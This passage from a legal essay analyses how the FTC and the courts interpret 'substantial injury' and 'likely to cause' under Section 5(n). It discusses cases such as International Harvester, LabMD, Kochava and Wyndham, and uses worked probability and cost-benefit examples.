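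Her objection about hindsight is stronger. Harvester had to decide in 1963 whether to warn its customers, without the next 18 years of accident reports. Accident counts are still good evidence of the risk at the time of sale, just as a long series of rolls is evidence of whether a die was loaded from the start. Douglas could use them without blaming or excusing the company for its luck. But accident counts are useful only when the accident has had enough chances to happen. If Harvester had sold 1,000 tractors instead of 1.3 million, it would probably have seen no injuries at all, though every farmer would have faced the same danger.

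Bailey's example of the 130 farmers also shows a weakness in relying on a percentage. A rate of 0.01 percent could mean one injury or a thousand, depending on how many tractors the company sold. Douglas could answer that the Commission would count all 130 victims when it weighed the injury under the unfairness test. That answer works for unfairness but does not explain why the number of victims should be irrelevant to what a seller may honestly leave unsaid.

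Douglas's remark about indirect evidence is the part of this exchange that matters most for a danger with no history, because it means the Commission can estimate a risk before anyone has been hurt. The remark did not affect the outcome, since Harvester's accidents supplied plenty of direct evidence. Douglas also did not say what sort of indirect evidence he would accept or how strong it would have to be, and he was answering an argument about deception, not unfairness. Bailey thought unfairness offered "far fewer guarantees" that the Commission would correct a seller's silence before somebody got hurt.

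### A toy, a television advertisement and some razor blades

To show that twelve injuries were enough, Douglas cited three earlier cases, which he said concerned injuries "less numerous and less severe".

The Federal Trade Commission (1965) decided one such case, involving the New York toy distributor Stupell Originals, after a contested hearing. Stupell sold the Puncherino, a plastic ball on a rubber string attached to a pair of goggles. A child wore the goggles and punched the ball, which sprang back toward the face. The goggles had no lenses, only plastic bars with gaps of about five-sixteenths of an inch. Stupell admitted that the string would eventually break, and a loose end could then fly through a gap and hit the child's eye. It had sold about 378,240 of the toys in two years. The Commission had evidence of three eye injuries, to children aged six and seven and to a father showing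 his daughter how the toy worked.

Three injuries among 378,240 toys is a rate of about 0.0008 percent, almost the same as for Harvester's tractors. Yet the Commission found Stupell's failure to warn both unfair and deceptive. Dixon, who also wrote this opinion, reasoned that most people assume a toy on sale is safe for children. The packaging made matters worse because it showed goggles with yellow glass or some other covering over the eyes. Commissioner Jones agreed that the picture was false but dissented on the failure to warn. Jones argued that the string and the gaps were plain to see, and that a duty to warn about them would force every toy seller to list all the ways its products might break. Douglas raised much the same concern about tractors 19 years later.

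Bailey relied on *Stupell* to show that Harvester had deceived its customers. Douglas answered that the law of unfairness was poorly developed in 1965, so the Commission had to describe most cases as deception. He did not question the result but said the agency would now bring such a case under unfairness. *Stupell* is therefore good evidence that the Commission has long acted against rare injuries, but weaker evidence of what the modern test requires. The Commission decided it 15 years before the Policy Statement and did not weigh the injuries against the cost of a warning.

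The other two cases ended in consent orders, in which a company settles by accepting restrictions and the Commission does not have to prove its case at a hearing. Uncle Ben's, the rice company, accepted an order in 1977 over a television advertisement that showed a child cooking without an adult present. The Commission feared that children would copy the child in the advertisement. Philip Morris settled in 1973 over free sample razor blades that small children could have picked up.

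| Case | Danger | Known scale | Known injuries | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philip Morris (1973) | Sample razor blades within children's reach | Not given in *International Harvester* | None mentioned there | Consent order |
| Uncle Ben's (1977) | Children copying a child who cooks alone | Not given in *International Harvester* | None mentioned there | Consent order |
| Stupell (1965) | Rubber string hitting the eye | 378,240 toys | 3 | Contested order to warn buyers |
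| International Harvester (1984) | Burning fuel | 1.3 million tractors | 12, including 1 death | Contested finding, no order |

The two consent orders come closest to a ban on pure risk. Douglas described what children might do with the blades or after seeing the advertisement, but he mentioned no child who had been harmed. The FTC cited the razor blades in its Policy Statement as its only example of an unwarranted safety risk, and added that it might not be the right agency to act if another agency had primary responsibility for the danger.

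Neither settlement shows that the Commission would have won in court, because a company may settle when a lawsuit would cost more than changing an advertisement. Bailey also objected that cases like *Philip Morris* generally involved a finding of deception as well, which makes it hard to know whether the risk alone would have been enough.

Both cases also resemble Harvester's tractors more than a single possible disaster, because the risk was spread over many people. A company that leaves razor blades at enough homes will eventually reach one with a curious toddler, and an advertiser on national television can expect at least a few children to copy what they see.

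### The chance of any injury at all

The calculation used for the heaters shows how an accident rate below 0.001 percent could support a finding of substantial injury. If the 1.3 million tractors caused injuries independently at the observed rate, the chance of at least one serious injury would be

1 − (1 − 12/1,300,000)^1,300,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−12) ≈ 0.999994

or about 99.9994 percent. The tractors were not perfectly independent, because a hot summer or a more volatile blend of gasoline made many of them more dangerous at the same time. Still, each geyser required a particular driver to open a particular cap, and no single event could have set off the whole fleet.

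The relevant probability is the chance of injury across all the tractors together. The Commission had challenged Harvester's failure to warn its customers in general, and under Section 5(n), which Congress passed ten years later, the test is also whether a "practice" is likely to injure "consumers".

Under the threshold reading, Harvester's conduct would meet almost any minimum probability a court might choose, even 99 percent. It would also satisfy the sliding-scale reading, since the burns were so severe. *International Harvester* does not help in choosing between the two readings, because the result is the same under both. But under that decision, a company cannot escape the unfairness test merely by showing that each product it sold was very unlikely to hurt anyone.

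A single catastrophic risk, like the industrial process in the earlier example, would be a much harder case because there would be no accident record and probably no victims. The Commission could cite Douglas's willingness to use indirect evidence and his concern for very severe harm, but it would still have to show that one very small chance was a "significant risk". Douglas never had to decide how small a significant risk could be.

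## Significant risk: a minimum probability or a sliding scale

International Harvester's tractors were almost certain to burn somebody, so the Commission did not have to say how small a "significant risk" could be. The question matters when a harm would be grave but will probably never happen. Lawyers have argued both for a sliding scale and for a minimum probability, and the two could also be combined.

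### The readings defined

Write p for the probability that a practice will cause a harm, and m for the magnitude of that harm. Under the sliding-scale reading, a risk is significant if its expected harm reaches some level k:

p × m ≥ k

The required probability is therefore k/m, which shrinks toward zero as the harm grows. Under the threshold reading, the probability must reach a floor f:

p ≥ f

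The harm must still be big enough to count as substantial, but making it bigger does not lower the floor. The mixed reading applies both conditions at once:

p × m ≥ k and p ≥ f

Here the required probability falls as the harm becomes more severe, but it stops falling at f.

Neither Congress nor the Commission has put a figure on k or f. Suppose, for illustration, that k is $5 million and that the threshold reading has a floor of 10%. The mixed reading can have a lower floor, say 1 in 1,000, because its other condition already excludes small expected harms. The table shows the probability each reading would require.

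| Harm if it happens | Sliding scale | Threshold | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| $100 million | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| $1 billion | 0.5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| $10 billion | 0.05% | 10% | 0.1% |
| $10 trillion | 0.00005% | 10% | 0.1% |

The telephone company's certain $10 million overcharge passes under every reading. So do the million heaters, which have an expected harm of $10 million and about a 97% chance of causing at least $5 million in injuries. The industrial process, with its one in a million chance of a $10 trillion accident, passes only under the sliding scale, which requires half that chance, or 1 in 2 million. The mixed reading's floor is 1,000 times higher than the process's chance of an accident, and the 10% floor is 100,000 times higher.

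Changing k would not distinguish these practices under the sliding scale, because their expected harm is identical. If k were $20 million, none of them would count as a significant risk. Under the mixed reading, the result for the industrial process depends entirely on the floor. With a floor of 1 in 10 million, the process would count as a significant risk.

A minimum probability can produce odd results. If the minimum is 10%, an 11% chance of losing $10 million could be a substantial injury, but a 9% chance of losing $10 trillion could not. Supporters of the sliding scale can fairly object to such a rule, and the ordinary meaning of "significant" also supports their view.

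Under a sliding scale, the requirement of substantial injury would exclude very little, because any probability above zero would satisfy it if the imagined harm were large enough. A minimum probability also fits the word "likely" better. The size of the harm would still matter, because the Commission must weigh the injury against the benefits of the practice.

The mixed reading avoids both extremes, but it needs a figure for the floor, and Section 5(n) doesn't give one. If the floor is high, the sliding scale has little effect. With k at $5 million and a floor of 50%, the required probability falls only as the harm rises from $5 million to $10 million, then stays at 50%. With a floor of 1 in 1,000, it keeps falling until the harm reaches $5 billion.

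Whichever reading is right, the Commission also has to choose a period over which to measure the risk. A plant with a 2% chance of an accident each year has about an 18% chance over ten years, so its risk is below a 10% minimum over one year but above it over ten. Expected harm also grows with the period, and Congress did not say how far ahead to look.

### LabMD and the word "likely"

The fullest argument about these readings came in the FTC's case against LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory. According to Judge Tjoflat's opinion in *LabMD, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2018), between July 2007 and May 2008 a file-sharing program on an office computer let anyone on a network with millions of users download a file containing the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of 9,300 people. Tiversa, a data security firm, took a copy and told the FTC after LabMD declined to buy its services.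 The FTC had no evidence that anyone misused the file.

D. Michael Chappell, the agency's chief administrative law judge, dismissed the complaint in November 2015. He held that "likely" means "probable", not "merely possible", according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. He wrote that the staff had at best proved the "possibility" of harm, a passage the FTC quoted when it announced his decision. He was struck that nobody could name a victim after so many years.

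The staff also argued more broadly that harm was likely for everyone whose records LabMD held, even people whose data had never leaked, because the whole network was "at risk" of a breach. WilmerHale's *ALJ Dismisses FTC's LabMD Complaint* (2015), a law firm's account of the decision, reports that Chappell rejected this argument because the evidence did not "assess the degree of the alleged risk". He also feared that if risk alone were enough, every company with unreasonable security would be liable, even if harm was unlikely.

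Chappell's objections have different consequences. If "likely" means "probable", a 5% chance of harm fails the test however well the staff prove it. But if the staff offer not even a rough estimate of the probability, they should lose under the sliding scale too, because nobody can multiply the magnitude of harm by an unknown probability.

#### Ohlhausen's question

The staff appealed to the commissioners, who heard argument in March 2016. Chairwoman Edith Ramirez asked whether the staff were effectively reading the word "likely" out of the statute. Laura Riposo VanDruff, arguing for the staff, said no and relied on the "significant risk" that LabMD's poor security had created, according to JD Supra's *FTC Reviews Case Over Legal Standard For Data Security Enforcement Action*. Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen asked whether a significant risk was a kind of "substantial injury" or a way of showing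 that a practice was "likely to cause" one.

The outcome of a case could depend on whether "significant risk" describes the injury itself or explains "likely to cause". Footnote 12 treats a significant risk as a form of substantial injury. On that view, a company that creates such a risk has already caused the injury, even if no theft or fire ever follows, so the word "likely" does not apply. If "significant risk" instead explains "likely to cause", the injury is the theft or fire, and the Commission must show that this event is likely.

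The industrial process certainly creates a one in a million risk of disaster. If that risk counts as the injury, the Commission only has to persuade a court that a one in a million chance of losing $10 trillion is "significant", which is at least arguable. If the injury is the accident itself, the Commission has to call a one in a million event "likely", which hardly anyone would do.

Treating risk as an injury could also lower the bar twice. Since the Commission may act against a practice that is merely likely to cause substantial injury, it might accuse a company of being likely to create a significant risk. Suppose a company has a 60% chance of leaving its network open to intruders, and an open network has a 5% chance of leading to a theft:

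0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03

The chance of a theft is only 3%, yet a lawyer could describe the company as likely to cause a substantial injury.

TechFreedom, a think tank that opposed the case, thought the staff were taking this route to avoid having to establish any particular likelihood of harm. It warned that since no security system is invulnerable, any company that collects customers' data could be breaking the law. The warning is overstated, because the risk would still have to be significant and the Commission would still have to weigh the cost of better security. But TechFreedom is right that companies would lose the protection of the word "likely".

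#### The Commission's answer

In July 2016 the commissioners unanimously reversed Chappell, holding that a significant risk of injury meets the "likely to cause" standard. In a passage that Inside Privacy, a legal blog, quotes, they said they would consider both the probability of an injury and its seriousness. If the potential injury was large, a practice could be unfair "even if the likelihood of the injury occurring is low". The commissioners did not require "precise quantification", only "an overall understanding of the level of risk and harm".

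In LabMD, the Commissioners thought the risk was significant because the file had been available to millions of people for 11 months, and because criminals had both the means and the motive to look for such files. The law firm Perkins Coie (2016) notes that the Commissioners also gave an independent ground for their decision, which was that the disclosure of medical information to Tiversa was itself a substantial injury. That ground doesn't depend on probability, since the disclosure had already happened.

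The Commission's formula is clearly not a fixed threshold, but it isn't a pure sliding scale either. The commissioners did not say how low the likelihood of harm could be, or that a large enough harm would make up for any probability, however small. A sliding scale with a low minimum probability would fit their words equally well.

In *LabMD*, the Commission argued that Congress had approved the 1980 discussion of substantial injury, which linked the likelihood of harm with its severity, as Hogan Lovells' *FTC Unanimously Overturns Dismissal of LabMD Security Practices Case* explains. WilmerHale's *LabMD Opinion Reverses ALJ Decision* says the Commission also cited *International Harvester* for the proposition that a risk of "less than .001 percent" could be enough when people might die, and the *Wyndham* case on hotel data breaches to support considering risk.

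*International Harvester* is weaker support than it looks. The figure of .001 percent was the accident rate per tractor, and the chance that the tractors would injure somebody was more than 99.99%. Unlike the tractor risk, the risk to LabMD's patients depended largely on one event, a criminal finding the file. Suppose there was a 5% chance of that, and that the criminal would then have defrauded all 9,300 people. Each person's risk would have been 5%, and so would the chance that anyone was hurt. If the 5% risks had been independent, the expected number of victims would still have been 465, but it would have been virtually certain that somebody was hurt. LabMD's patients faced something closer to a small-scale version of a single catastrophic risk, and *International Harvester* is not evidence that a low chance of such an event was enough.

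#### The Eleventh Circuit

LabMD appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Atlanta, and asked it to suspend the Commission's order during the appeal. The court agreed in November 2016, in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2016). The judges reviewed the definitions of "likely" in the dictionaries the Commission had used. One was having a "high probability", LabMD's preferred meaning, and the judges accepted that the Commission could reasonably reject it. The others were "probable" and "reasonably expected". The judges thought both set a higher bar than the Commission had, and they refused to interpret the word "to include something that has a low likelihood".

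Their reasoning favors the threshold reading, with a minimum probability somewhere between low and high. It is also consistent with a mixed reading that has the same minimum, though the sliding scale would then have little effect. Either reading would give the same result for the industrial process.

The order is limited as authority because the judges could suspend the Commission's decision by finding only that LabMD had raised a serious legal question, not that LabMD was right. They also addressed only one side of Ohlhausen's question. They quoted the Policy Statement's sentence about "merely speculative harms" but did not mention footnote 12, which qualifies it, and so did not consider whether a significant risk might itself be a substantial injury.

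When the court heard the full appeal in 2017, LabMD's lawyers again urged the judges not to accept that a likely injury could include one of low likelihood, according to JD Supra's *Case Update in Consumer Data Breach*. The court decided the case without returning to the meaning of "likely", so the question stayed open. Tjoflat assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's poor security was unfair, but held that the Commission's order was unenforceable because it required LabMD to run a reasonably designed security program instead of requiring it to stop doing something specific.

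### Kochava and the risk from location data

The next important test was the FTC's August 2022 lawsuit against Kochava, an Idaho company that sold phone location records. The data came from about 35 million active users a day and showed each phone's position roughly every fifteen minutes. Each record included the phone's advertising identifier. The FTC argued that buyers could follow people to abortion clinics, places of worship or shelters, and that this exposed them to "stigma, discrimination, physical violence, [and] emotional distress".

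Judge B. Lynn Winmill of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho dismissed the complaint in May 2023. In his *Memorandum Decision and Order*, he agreed that a company could substantially injure people by exposing them to a significant risk of harm from others, but he wrote that the FTC had not "attached any degree of probability to those risks". A footnote lists 19 phrases from the complaint, such as "could be used" and "it is possible", that meant only that harm might happen. Winmill noted that in 2017 a California judge had dismissed a similar claim against D-Link over weak cybersecurity because the FTC had alleged a "mere possibility" of injury.

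Winmill used "significant risk" in both ways that Ohlhausen had distinguished. He quoted Judge McKeown's opinion in *Neovi* to say that a company can "cause" substantial injury merely by creating a significant risk of concrete harm, which makes the risk itself an injury. A page later he told the FTC to allege that Kochava's practices were "likely" to lead to injury, which makes "significant risk" a measure of probability. He did not choose between the two meanings, and did not need to for this complaint, because the FTC had not alleged any probability of injury.

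The FTC tried again in June 2023 with a much longer complaint. It alleged that Kochava also sold names, addresses, incomes and lists of the apps on people's phones, and that buyers could easily link these to the location data. It also gave examples of people who had suffered harm after someone disclosed data of this kind. Kochava objected that none of the examples involved its own data. Winmill answered in the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2024) that this "misses the point", because harm from the sale of similar data made it more believable that Kochava's sales were likely to cause harm too.

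This is useful to the FTC, because the agency can support a claim about one company's risk with evidence about other companies. But Winmill was relying on injuries that had happened to somebody, so he did not have to consider a kind of harm that had never occurred. He also did not find that harm was likely, because at that stage of a lawsuit a judge assumes that the allegations are true and asks only whether the claim is plausible.

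In *Misinterpreting Section 5(n) of the FTC Act*, the law professor Douglas Meal (2024) argues that the court, among other errors, wrongly equated "likely" with "significant risk", and warns that this could expand the agency's power well beyond data privacy. The Eleventh Circuit's stay order gives this complaint some support. A 2% chance of a violent attack could be significant without being likely. But Winmill never held that a risk of any particular size was enough, so his rulings do not show how much the two terms would differ in practice.

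In February 2025 he rejected Kochava's third motion to dismiss, finding that the company had "recycled" old arguments, as Bloomberg Law's *Kochava Can't Escape FTC's Unfair Location Data Selling Claims* (2025) reported. The parties settled before trial and submitted the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) to the court on 4 May 2026. Kochava and the subsidiary that had taken over its data business neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to the law firm Willkie (2026). They agreed not to sell sensitive location data unless the consumer expressly consents and the data is used to provide a service directly to that consumer.

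Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, reported that the FTC finalized the settlement that month, though Proskauer's *FTC Remains on the Location Data Beat* (2026) still called it "proposed" in early June. Because the case settled, the FTC did not have to prove at trial that the risk to phone users was significant, and no appeals court reviewed Winmill's use of the phrase. In a later order, the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho called the FTC's theories of harm "somewhat novel".

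### The end of deference to the agency

When the Eleventh Circuit suspended the LabMD order, it applied *Chevron* deference, a rule named after a 1984 Supreme Court decision. Judges had to accept the responsible agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if they would have chosen a different one. The Supreme Court abolished the rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute most likely means.

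This weakens the Commission's view that "likely" can include a low likelihood. The Eleventh Circuit judges doubted that the view was even reasonable, so they would be unlikely to call it the best one. Judges elsewhere might once have accepted it as one of several permissible readings, but the Commission now has to convince them that it is right.

The Commission has two possible replies. One is that Congress may still leave a question to an agency's discretion, and under *Loper Bright* judges must respect that choice and enforce its limits. Congress did deliberately leave the word "unfair" for the Commission to develop. But Section 5(n) gives the Commission "no authority" to call a practice unfair unless certain conditions, including likelihood, are met. It would be strange for Congress to limit an agency's power and also let the agency decide where the limit lies.

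The other reply is that judges may still give weight to an agency's opinion if it is well reasoned and consistent, especially if it dates from about the time of the statute. Footnote 12 has a much stronger claim to that weight than the LabMD opinion. The commissioners wrote the footnote in 1980, 14 years before Congress put "substantial injury" into Section 5(n). In 2016, 22 years after the statute, their successors announced in LabMD that a "likely" injury could have a low likelihood.

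The Commission would therefore have a stronger argument if it gave the other answer to Ohlhausen's question, that Congress adopted the footnote along with the term "substantial injury". That argument needs no deference because it concerns what Congress enacted. In *Kochava*, Winmill used a similar principle, that Congress is presumed to adopt the accumulated meaning of the legal terms it borrows, to explain why "injury" covers invasions of privacy. His reasoning would apply at least as well to footnote 12.

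An obvious weakness of the argument is that Congress borrowed a term but also added "causes or is likely to cause", and judges try to read a statute so that every word has some effect. If any significant risk is already an injury, it is hard to think of a case that "likely to cause" would cover and "causes" would not, except the unusual one in which a company is likely to create a risk but has not yet done so.

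*Loper Bright* may change little in the Ninth Circuit, which covers Idaho, California and other western states. Winmill took his account of "significant risk" from *Neovi*, an appeals court decision that binds him, and did not defer to the Commission.

### What "concrete" excludes

For a risk to be significant, the Commission has to say what would happen and to whom, because footnote 12 requires the harm to be "concrete". In *Kochava*, for example, the FTC could describe a stranger using the data to find a person who had visited a clinic and then threatening or attacking that person. A claim that a product might have troubling consequences for society does not identify a concrete harm, even if the Commission can show that those consequences are 90% likely.

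"Concrete" does not mean "probable", since even the imaginary industrial accident is concrete. It also does not clearly exclude all intangible harms. Winmill thought that a severe enough invasion of privacy could be a substantial injury without financial loss or physical harm. The Eleventh Circuit was more doubtful. It noted LabMD's argument that a disclosure to one security firm, with no sign of misuse, was "purely conceptual", and thought the Commission might have been unreasonable to count it.

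Federal courts also use "concrete" in the separate law of standing, which determines who may sue. The Constitution limits these courts to real disputes, so a private plaintiff must have suffered a concrete injury. In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), a man sued a website that had published a false profile of him. The Supreme Court held that his injury had to be "real" and not "abstract", and that a company's violation of a statute does not always cause such an injury.

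The difference from footnote 12 is clearest in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). A credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches to names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. It had sent businesses the false alerts about 1,853 of them, and the Supreme Court allowed those people to claim damages. The other 6,332 could not, because their alerts had stayed in the bureau's files. They had faced a risk that a lender would see the alert and turn them away, but that had never happened.

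Under footnote 12, a significant risk of concrete harm can be enough for substantial injury, whereas a private plaintiff suing for damages must have already suffered a concrete harm. So the FTC could in principle have treated the danger to the 6,332 people as a substantial injury, even though they had no claim for damages of their own. The difference is smaller when a private plaintiff seeks an injunction, because the Supreme Court allows such a suit over a future harm that is sufficiently imminent and substantial.

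The FTC has relied on this distinction as both plaintiff and defendant. While it was suing Kochava over the risks to phone users, Kochava was suing the FTC in the same court. The FTC (2023) argued that Kochava lacked standing because "bare risk is an abstract concept". Its positions in the two suits were consistent because the FTC did not have to meet the test it was applying to Kochava. The commissioners had already rejected LabMD's attempt to hold the Commission to *Spokeo*. As Perkins Coie explains, they reasoned that the rules on standing govern private suits in federal court, not an agency's own proceedings, and that Section 5 exists partly to prevent harm before it occurs. When the FTC itself sues in federal court, it is enforcing federal law and does not have to show that it suffered a consumer's injury.

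An injury can also be concrete enough for a private lawsuit without being substantial. Meal gives the example of a small financial loss that affects only a few people. Each of them has standing to sue, but the Commission has long accepted that such a loss is not a substantial injury. Meal therefore objects to Winmill's use of standing cases to show that an invasion of privacy can be a substantial injury.

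## Weighing expected harm against benefits and costs

Once an injury counts as substantial, the Commission must still weigh it against the countervailing benefits of the practice. It is widely accepted that a harm should count in proportion to its probability at this second stage. Lawyers disagree about whether the same weighting applies when deciding if an injury is substantial in the first place.

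Testing likelihood before weighing harm against costs can change the result. Suppose the company running the industrial process with a one in a million chance of a $10 trillion accident has not fitted a $100 valve that would remove all the danger. The expected harm is $10 million, so hardly anyone would defend leaving the valve out. Yet under the threshold reading the Commission could not object, because such an unlikely accident would fail the first stage before the Commission could compare $10 million with $100.

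### Are the stages really separate?

The FTC set out substantial injury and offsetting benefits as separate tests in the Policy Statement, and Congress kept both in Section 5(n). Beales blurred the distinction in 2003 when he wrote that a substantial injury must be "large compared to any offsetting benefits".

The commissioners argued about this in a case against Apple in January 2014. In *Statement of Chairwoman Edith Ramirez and Commissioner Julie Brill*, Ramirez and Brill (2014) wrote that Apple had failed to get informed consent for charges that children ran up in mobile apps. After a parent entered a password, a child could keep buying for fifteen minutes. Commissioner Joshua Wright dissented, pointing out that the estimated harm was a tiny fraction of Apple's device sales. Like Beales, he said that a substantial injury had to be large compared with the benefits. According to Inside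 Privacy, Ramirez and Brill dismissed this as "incorrect".

The better reading of the statute is that an injury can be substantial without exceeding the benefits. If it had to exceed them, every substantial injury would automatically pass the separate test that weighs injury against benefits, and Congress would have had no reason to include that test.

Wright wanted the comparison to be an additional requirement for the Commission. But if the first test depended only on relative size, the comparison could also help the Commission, because an expected harm of $10 million is far larger than the price of a $100 valve. When the stages are separate, the price of the valve doesn't affect whether the injury is substantial.

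### The break-ins at Wyndham

The best-known judicial description of the weighing is in the Third Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015). The FTC alleged that hackers broke into the hotel company's network three times in 2008 and 2009 and took payment card details from more than 619,000 people, leading to at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges, or about $17 a person. Some of the alleged failings would have been cheap to fix. At one hotel, the user name and password for remote access were both "micros", the name of the software's developer. The FTC also said that Wyndham had not monitored its network for the malware from the first attack, which the hackers reused in the second.

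Wyndham argued that it had no fair notice of how much security the law required. Judge Ambro answered that Section 5(n) calls for a cost-benefit analysis. The relevant factors include "the probability and expected size" of the harms that consumers cannot reasonably avoid at a given level of security, and the costs to consumers of stronger security. He admitted that this standard was "far from precise", but thought Wyndham should have seen that it might fail the test, at least after the second attack.

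The case reached Ambro's court before trial, after the trial judge refused to dismiss the complaint, and the appeals judges took the FTC's allegations as true. They had agreed to decide only whether the agency could use its unfairness power against poor cybersecurity and whether Wyndham had fair notice. Wyndham had fair notice because it could foresee that a court might find its conduct unfair. Ambro left "for another day" whether the conduct failed the cost-benefit test, and he did not estimate any probability, harm or cost. The complaint alleged fraud that had already happened, so he also did not need to ask how likely it had been.

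The passage is still more than a passing remark, because Ambro could not decide whether the standard was too vague without saying what it was. The end of *Chevron* deference does not weaken it, because he interpreted the statute himself after Wyndham insisted that there was no FTC interpretation for the court to defer to. Abbott (2015), in *Wyndham Decision Highlights FTC Role in Cybersecurity*, expected the FTC to win future cases of this kind if it built a solid factual record on costs and benefits.

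*Wyndham* is good authority for considering the probability and size of harm together at the second stage, but much weaker authority for doing so at the first, where the Commission relied on it in *LabMD*. Manne and Stout (2019) object that Ambro was describing Section 5(n) as a whole, and they are right. They also point out that footnote 12 provides for adding up small harms to many people but does not mention multiplying a small risk by a large harm. This argument is less persuasive, given the ordinary meaning of "significant".

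### Learned Hand's formula

Judges had a formula for comparing precautions with risks long before *Wyndham*. In 1947 Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge in New York, considered whether a barge owner had been careless in leaving a barge with nobody aboard. It had broken loose and sunk. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of an accident without it (P) and the size of the loss if the accident happened (L). Failing to take the precaution is negligent if

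B < P × L

The right-hand side is the expected harm. If spending $500 on stronger ropes would remove a 1% chance of losing a $100,000 barge, the owner should buy the ropes, because $500 is less than the expected loss of $1,000.

Manne and Stout agree that Section 5(n) resembles negligence law, and they want the FTC to apply that law more rigorously. They object to what they call a "cyber Hand Formula", by which the Commission used the size of a possible harm to help show that the harm was likely.

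Hand's formula cannot settle the disagreement over whether a mere risk is an injury, because someone who sues for negligence must already have suffered harm before a judge compares B with P × L. Hand was asking what the owner should have done to prevent a sinking that had already occurred. The formula is a good model for the second stage of the unfairness test, but negligence law has no close equivalent of a first stage at which the harm is still only a possibility.

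### How much risk a precaution removes

The simple version of the formula assumes that a precaution removes the whole risk, which few precautions do. If a precaution lowers the probability of a loss from P₀ to P₁, it is worth taking when

B < (P₀ − P₁) × L

A hypothetical hotel chain has a 10% chance each year of a network break-in that would cost its guests $20 million, so the expected harm is $2 million a year. A firewall would cost $100,000 a year and reduce the chance of a break-in to 4%. Round-the-clock monitoring would cost another $500,000 a year and halve whatever chance remained.

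| Security | Yearly cost | Chance of a break-in | Expected harm | Cost plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | 10% | $2 million | $2 million |
| Firewall | $100,000 | 4% | $800,000 | $900,000 |
| Firewall and monitoring | $600,000 | 2% | $400,000 | $1 million |

The firewall is clearly worth its cost, since it prevents $1.2 million of expected harm for $100,000. Adding the monitoring would prevent only another $400,000 of expected harm and cost $500,000, so the chain should not add it.

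The monitoring's $500,000 cost should be compared with the expected harm it would prevent once the firewall is in place. Comparing it with the original expected harm of $2 million overstates the case for monitoring. Assessing the two measures as a package is also misleading, because together they prevent $1.6 million of expected harm for $600,000, but the firewall accounts for most of the gain. The monitoring would be worth more if the chain had no firewall, since it would then cut the chance of a break-in from 10% to 5% and prevent $1 million of expected harm, twice its cost.

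The same care is needed in describing the practice. If the FTC challenges the missing firewall, the injury is the additional risk to guests and the benefit is the money saved by not having one. If it challenges the chain's collection of card details altogether, it should count the whole risk and everything guests gain from booking and paying by card. Either comparison is sound, but it would be a mistake to weigh the whole risk against the cost of a firewall, or the value of the whole hotel business against the risk from not having one.

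In *Apple*, it is easy to confuse the benefit of the fifteen-minute purchase window with the benefit of not disclosing it. The window was convenient because users could buy without retyping a password, and Inside Privacy noted that Ramirez and Brill's statement did not discuss the benefit of a smoother experience. But Apple could have kept the window and told parents about it. If the objection was to Apple's silence, the benefit to weigh was the convenience of not having to read a notice, which is much smaller than the convenience of the window.

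### Which benefits and costs count

Hand's formula refers to the burden on the person who could have prevented the accident, while Section 5(n) refers to benefits "to consumers or to competition". A company's savings fit that description most clearly when they lead to lower prices. In *LabMD*, the Commission described the benefit of weak security as the money the laboratory saved by not improving it, which might have reached customers through lower prices.

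The FTC also counts the costs of a remedy, including paperwork, expense to the company, lost innovation, and any effect on investment or the flow of information. It said it might look to existing public policy to help decide how much weight to give each factor.

Side effects can count in favor of a remedy too. The Commission's "Holder Rule" of the 1970s allowed people who had bought defective goods on credit to raise their complaints against the lender. The rule burdened lenders but also gave them a reason to avoid financing dishonest sellers. The Commission expected that bad sellers would have to improve or leave the market, and that overall costs to society would fall.

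The Commission has sometimes left a practice alone after this weighing. Beales describes a proposal, which the Commission rejected, to stop lenders from charging borrowers for attorneys' fees when they collected a debt. The Commission considered it alongside the limits on loan contracts that Wald's court upheld in 1985. Lenders rarely recovered the full fees, so they already had a reason to keep them low. Any savings for borrowers would be losses for lenders, and borrowers who no longer risked paying the fees might fight more cases and push up legal costs for everyone.

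Lost innovation can be the largest of these costs, but it is also the hardest to estimate, because nobody can observe a product that a company never made. If a new product would be worth $50 million a year to consumers, a rule that delays it by six months costs them $25 million, probably far more than the paperwork. If the product had only a 10% chance of success, the expected cost of the delay would be $2.5 million. A regulator who discounts harms by their probability should discount benefits the same way.

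### Naming the factors without measuring them

Critics say that the FTC rarely does this arithmetic. In *When "Reasonable" Isn't*, Manne and Stout complain that the Commission lists some costs and benefits but does not analyze them. They give several examples. In *LabMD*, the Commission concluded that whatever the laboratory had saved did not outweigh the injury to patients. In its complaint against D-Link, which makes internet cameras and routers, it asserted that the injury outweighed any benefits. According to the company, the complaint did not address the cost of better security except to mention some free software. In a 2012 privacy report, the Commission acknowledged that new protections would have a cost and said it believed they would help consumers and businesses, but it did not compare the amounts.

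Settlements are often no more informative. Abbott found no sign that the FTC had asked whether fewer data breaches would justify the cost of the security measures it required. In their amicus brief in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, the policy groups ICLE and TechFreedom complained that companies could not tell which risks were worth the expense of preventing. They argued that the result was strict liability, under which a company is responsible for harm however careful it has been.

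Manne and Stout's best point is that hindsight can make a break-in seem less expensive to prevent than it was. Investigators may find that it began with a forgotten program that somebody could have removed for $2,000. Beforehand, the company might have had 500 places to look, at $2,000 each. Preventing the break-in would then have cost $1 million, although the search would also have reduced the risk from the other 499 weaknesses. Wright argued similarly in *Apple* that the designer of a complicated product has to choose between looking for every flaw in advance and fixing flaws as customers report them, and that the second is sometimes better for customers.

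Manne and Stout also argue that the Commission should count all the benefits of a business, not just the money it saved on security. They are right if they mean that a laboratory could have spent that money on serving its patients, which is why security is costly. But if the laboratory would have stayed in business with better security, its patients would still have had their tests, so the value of those tests is not a benefit of poor security.

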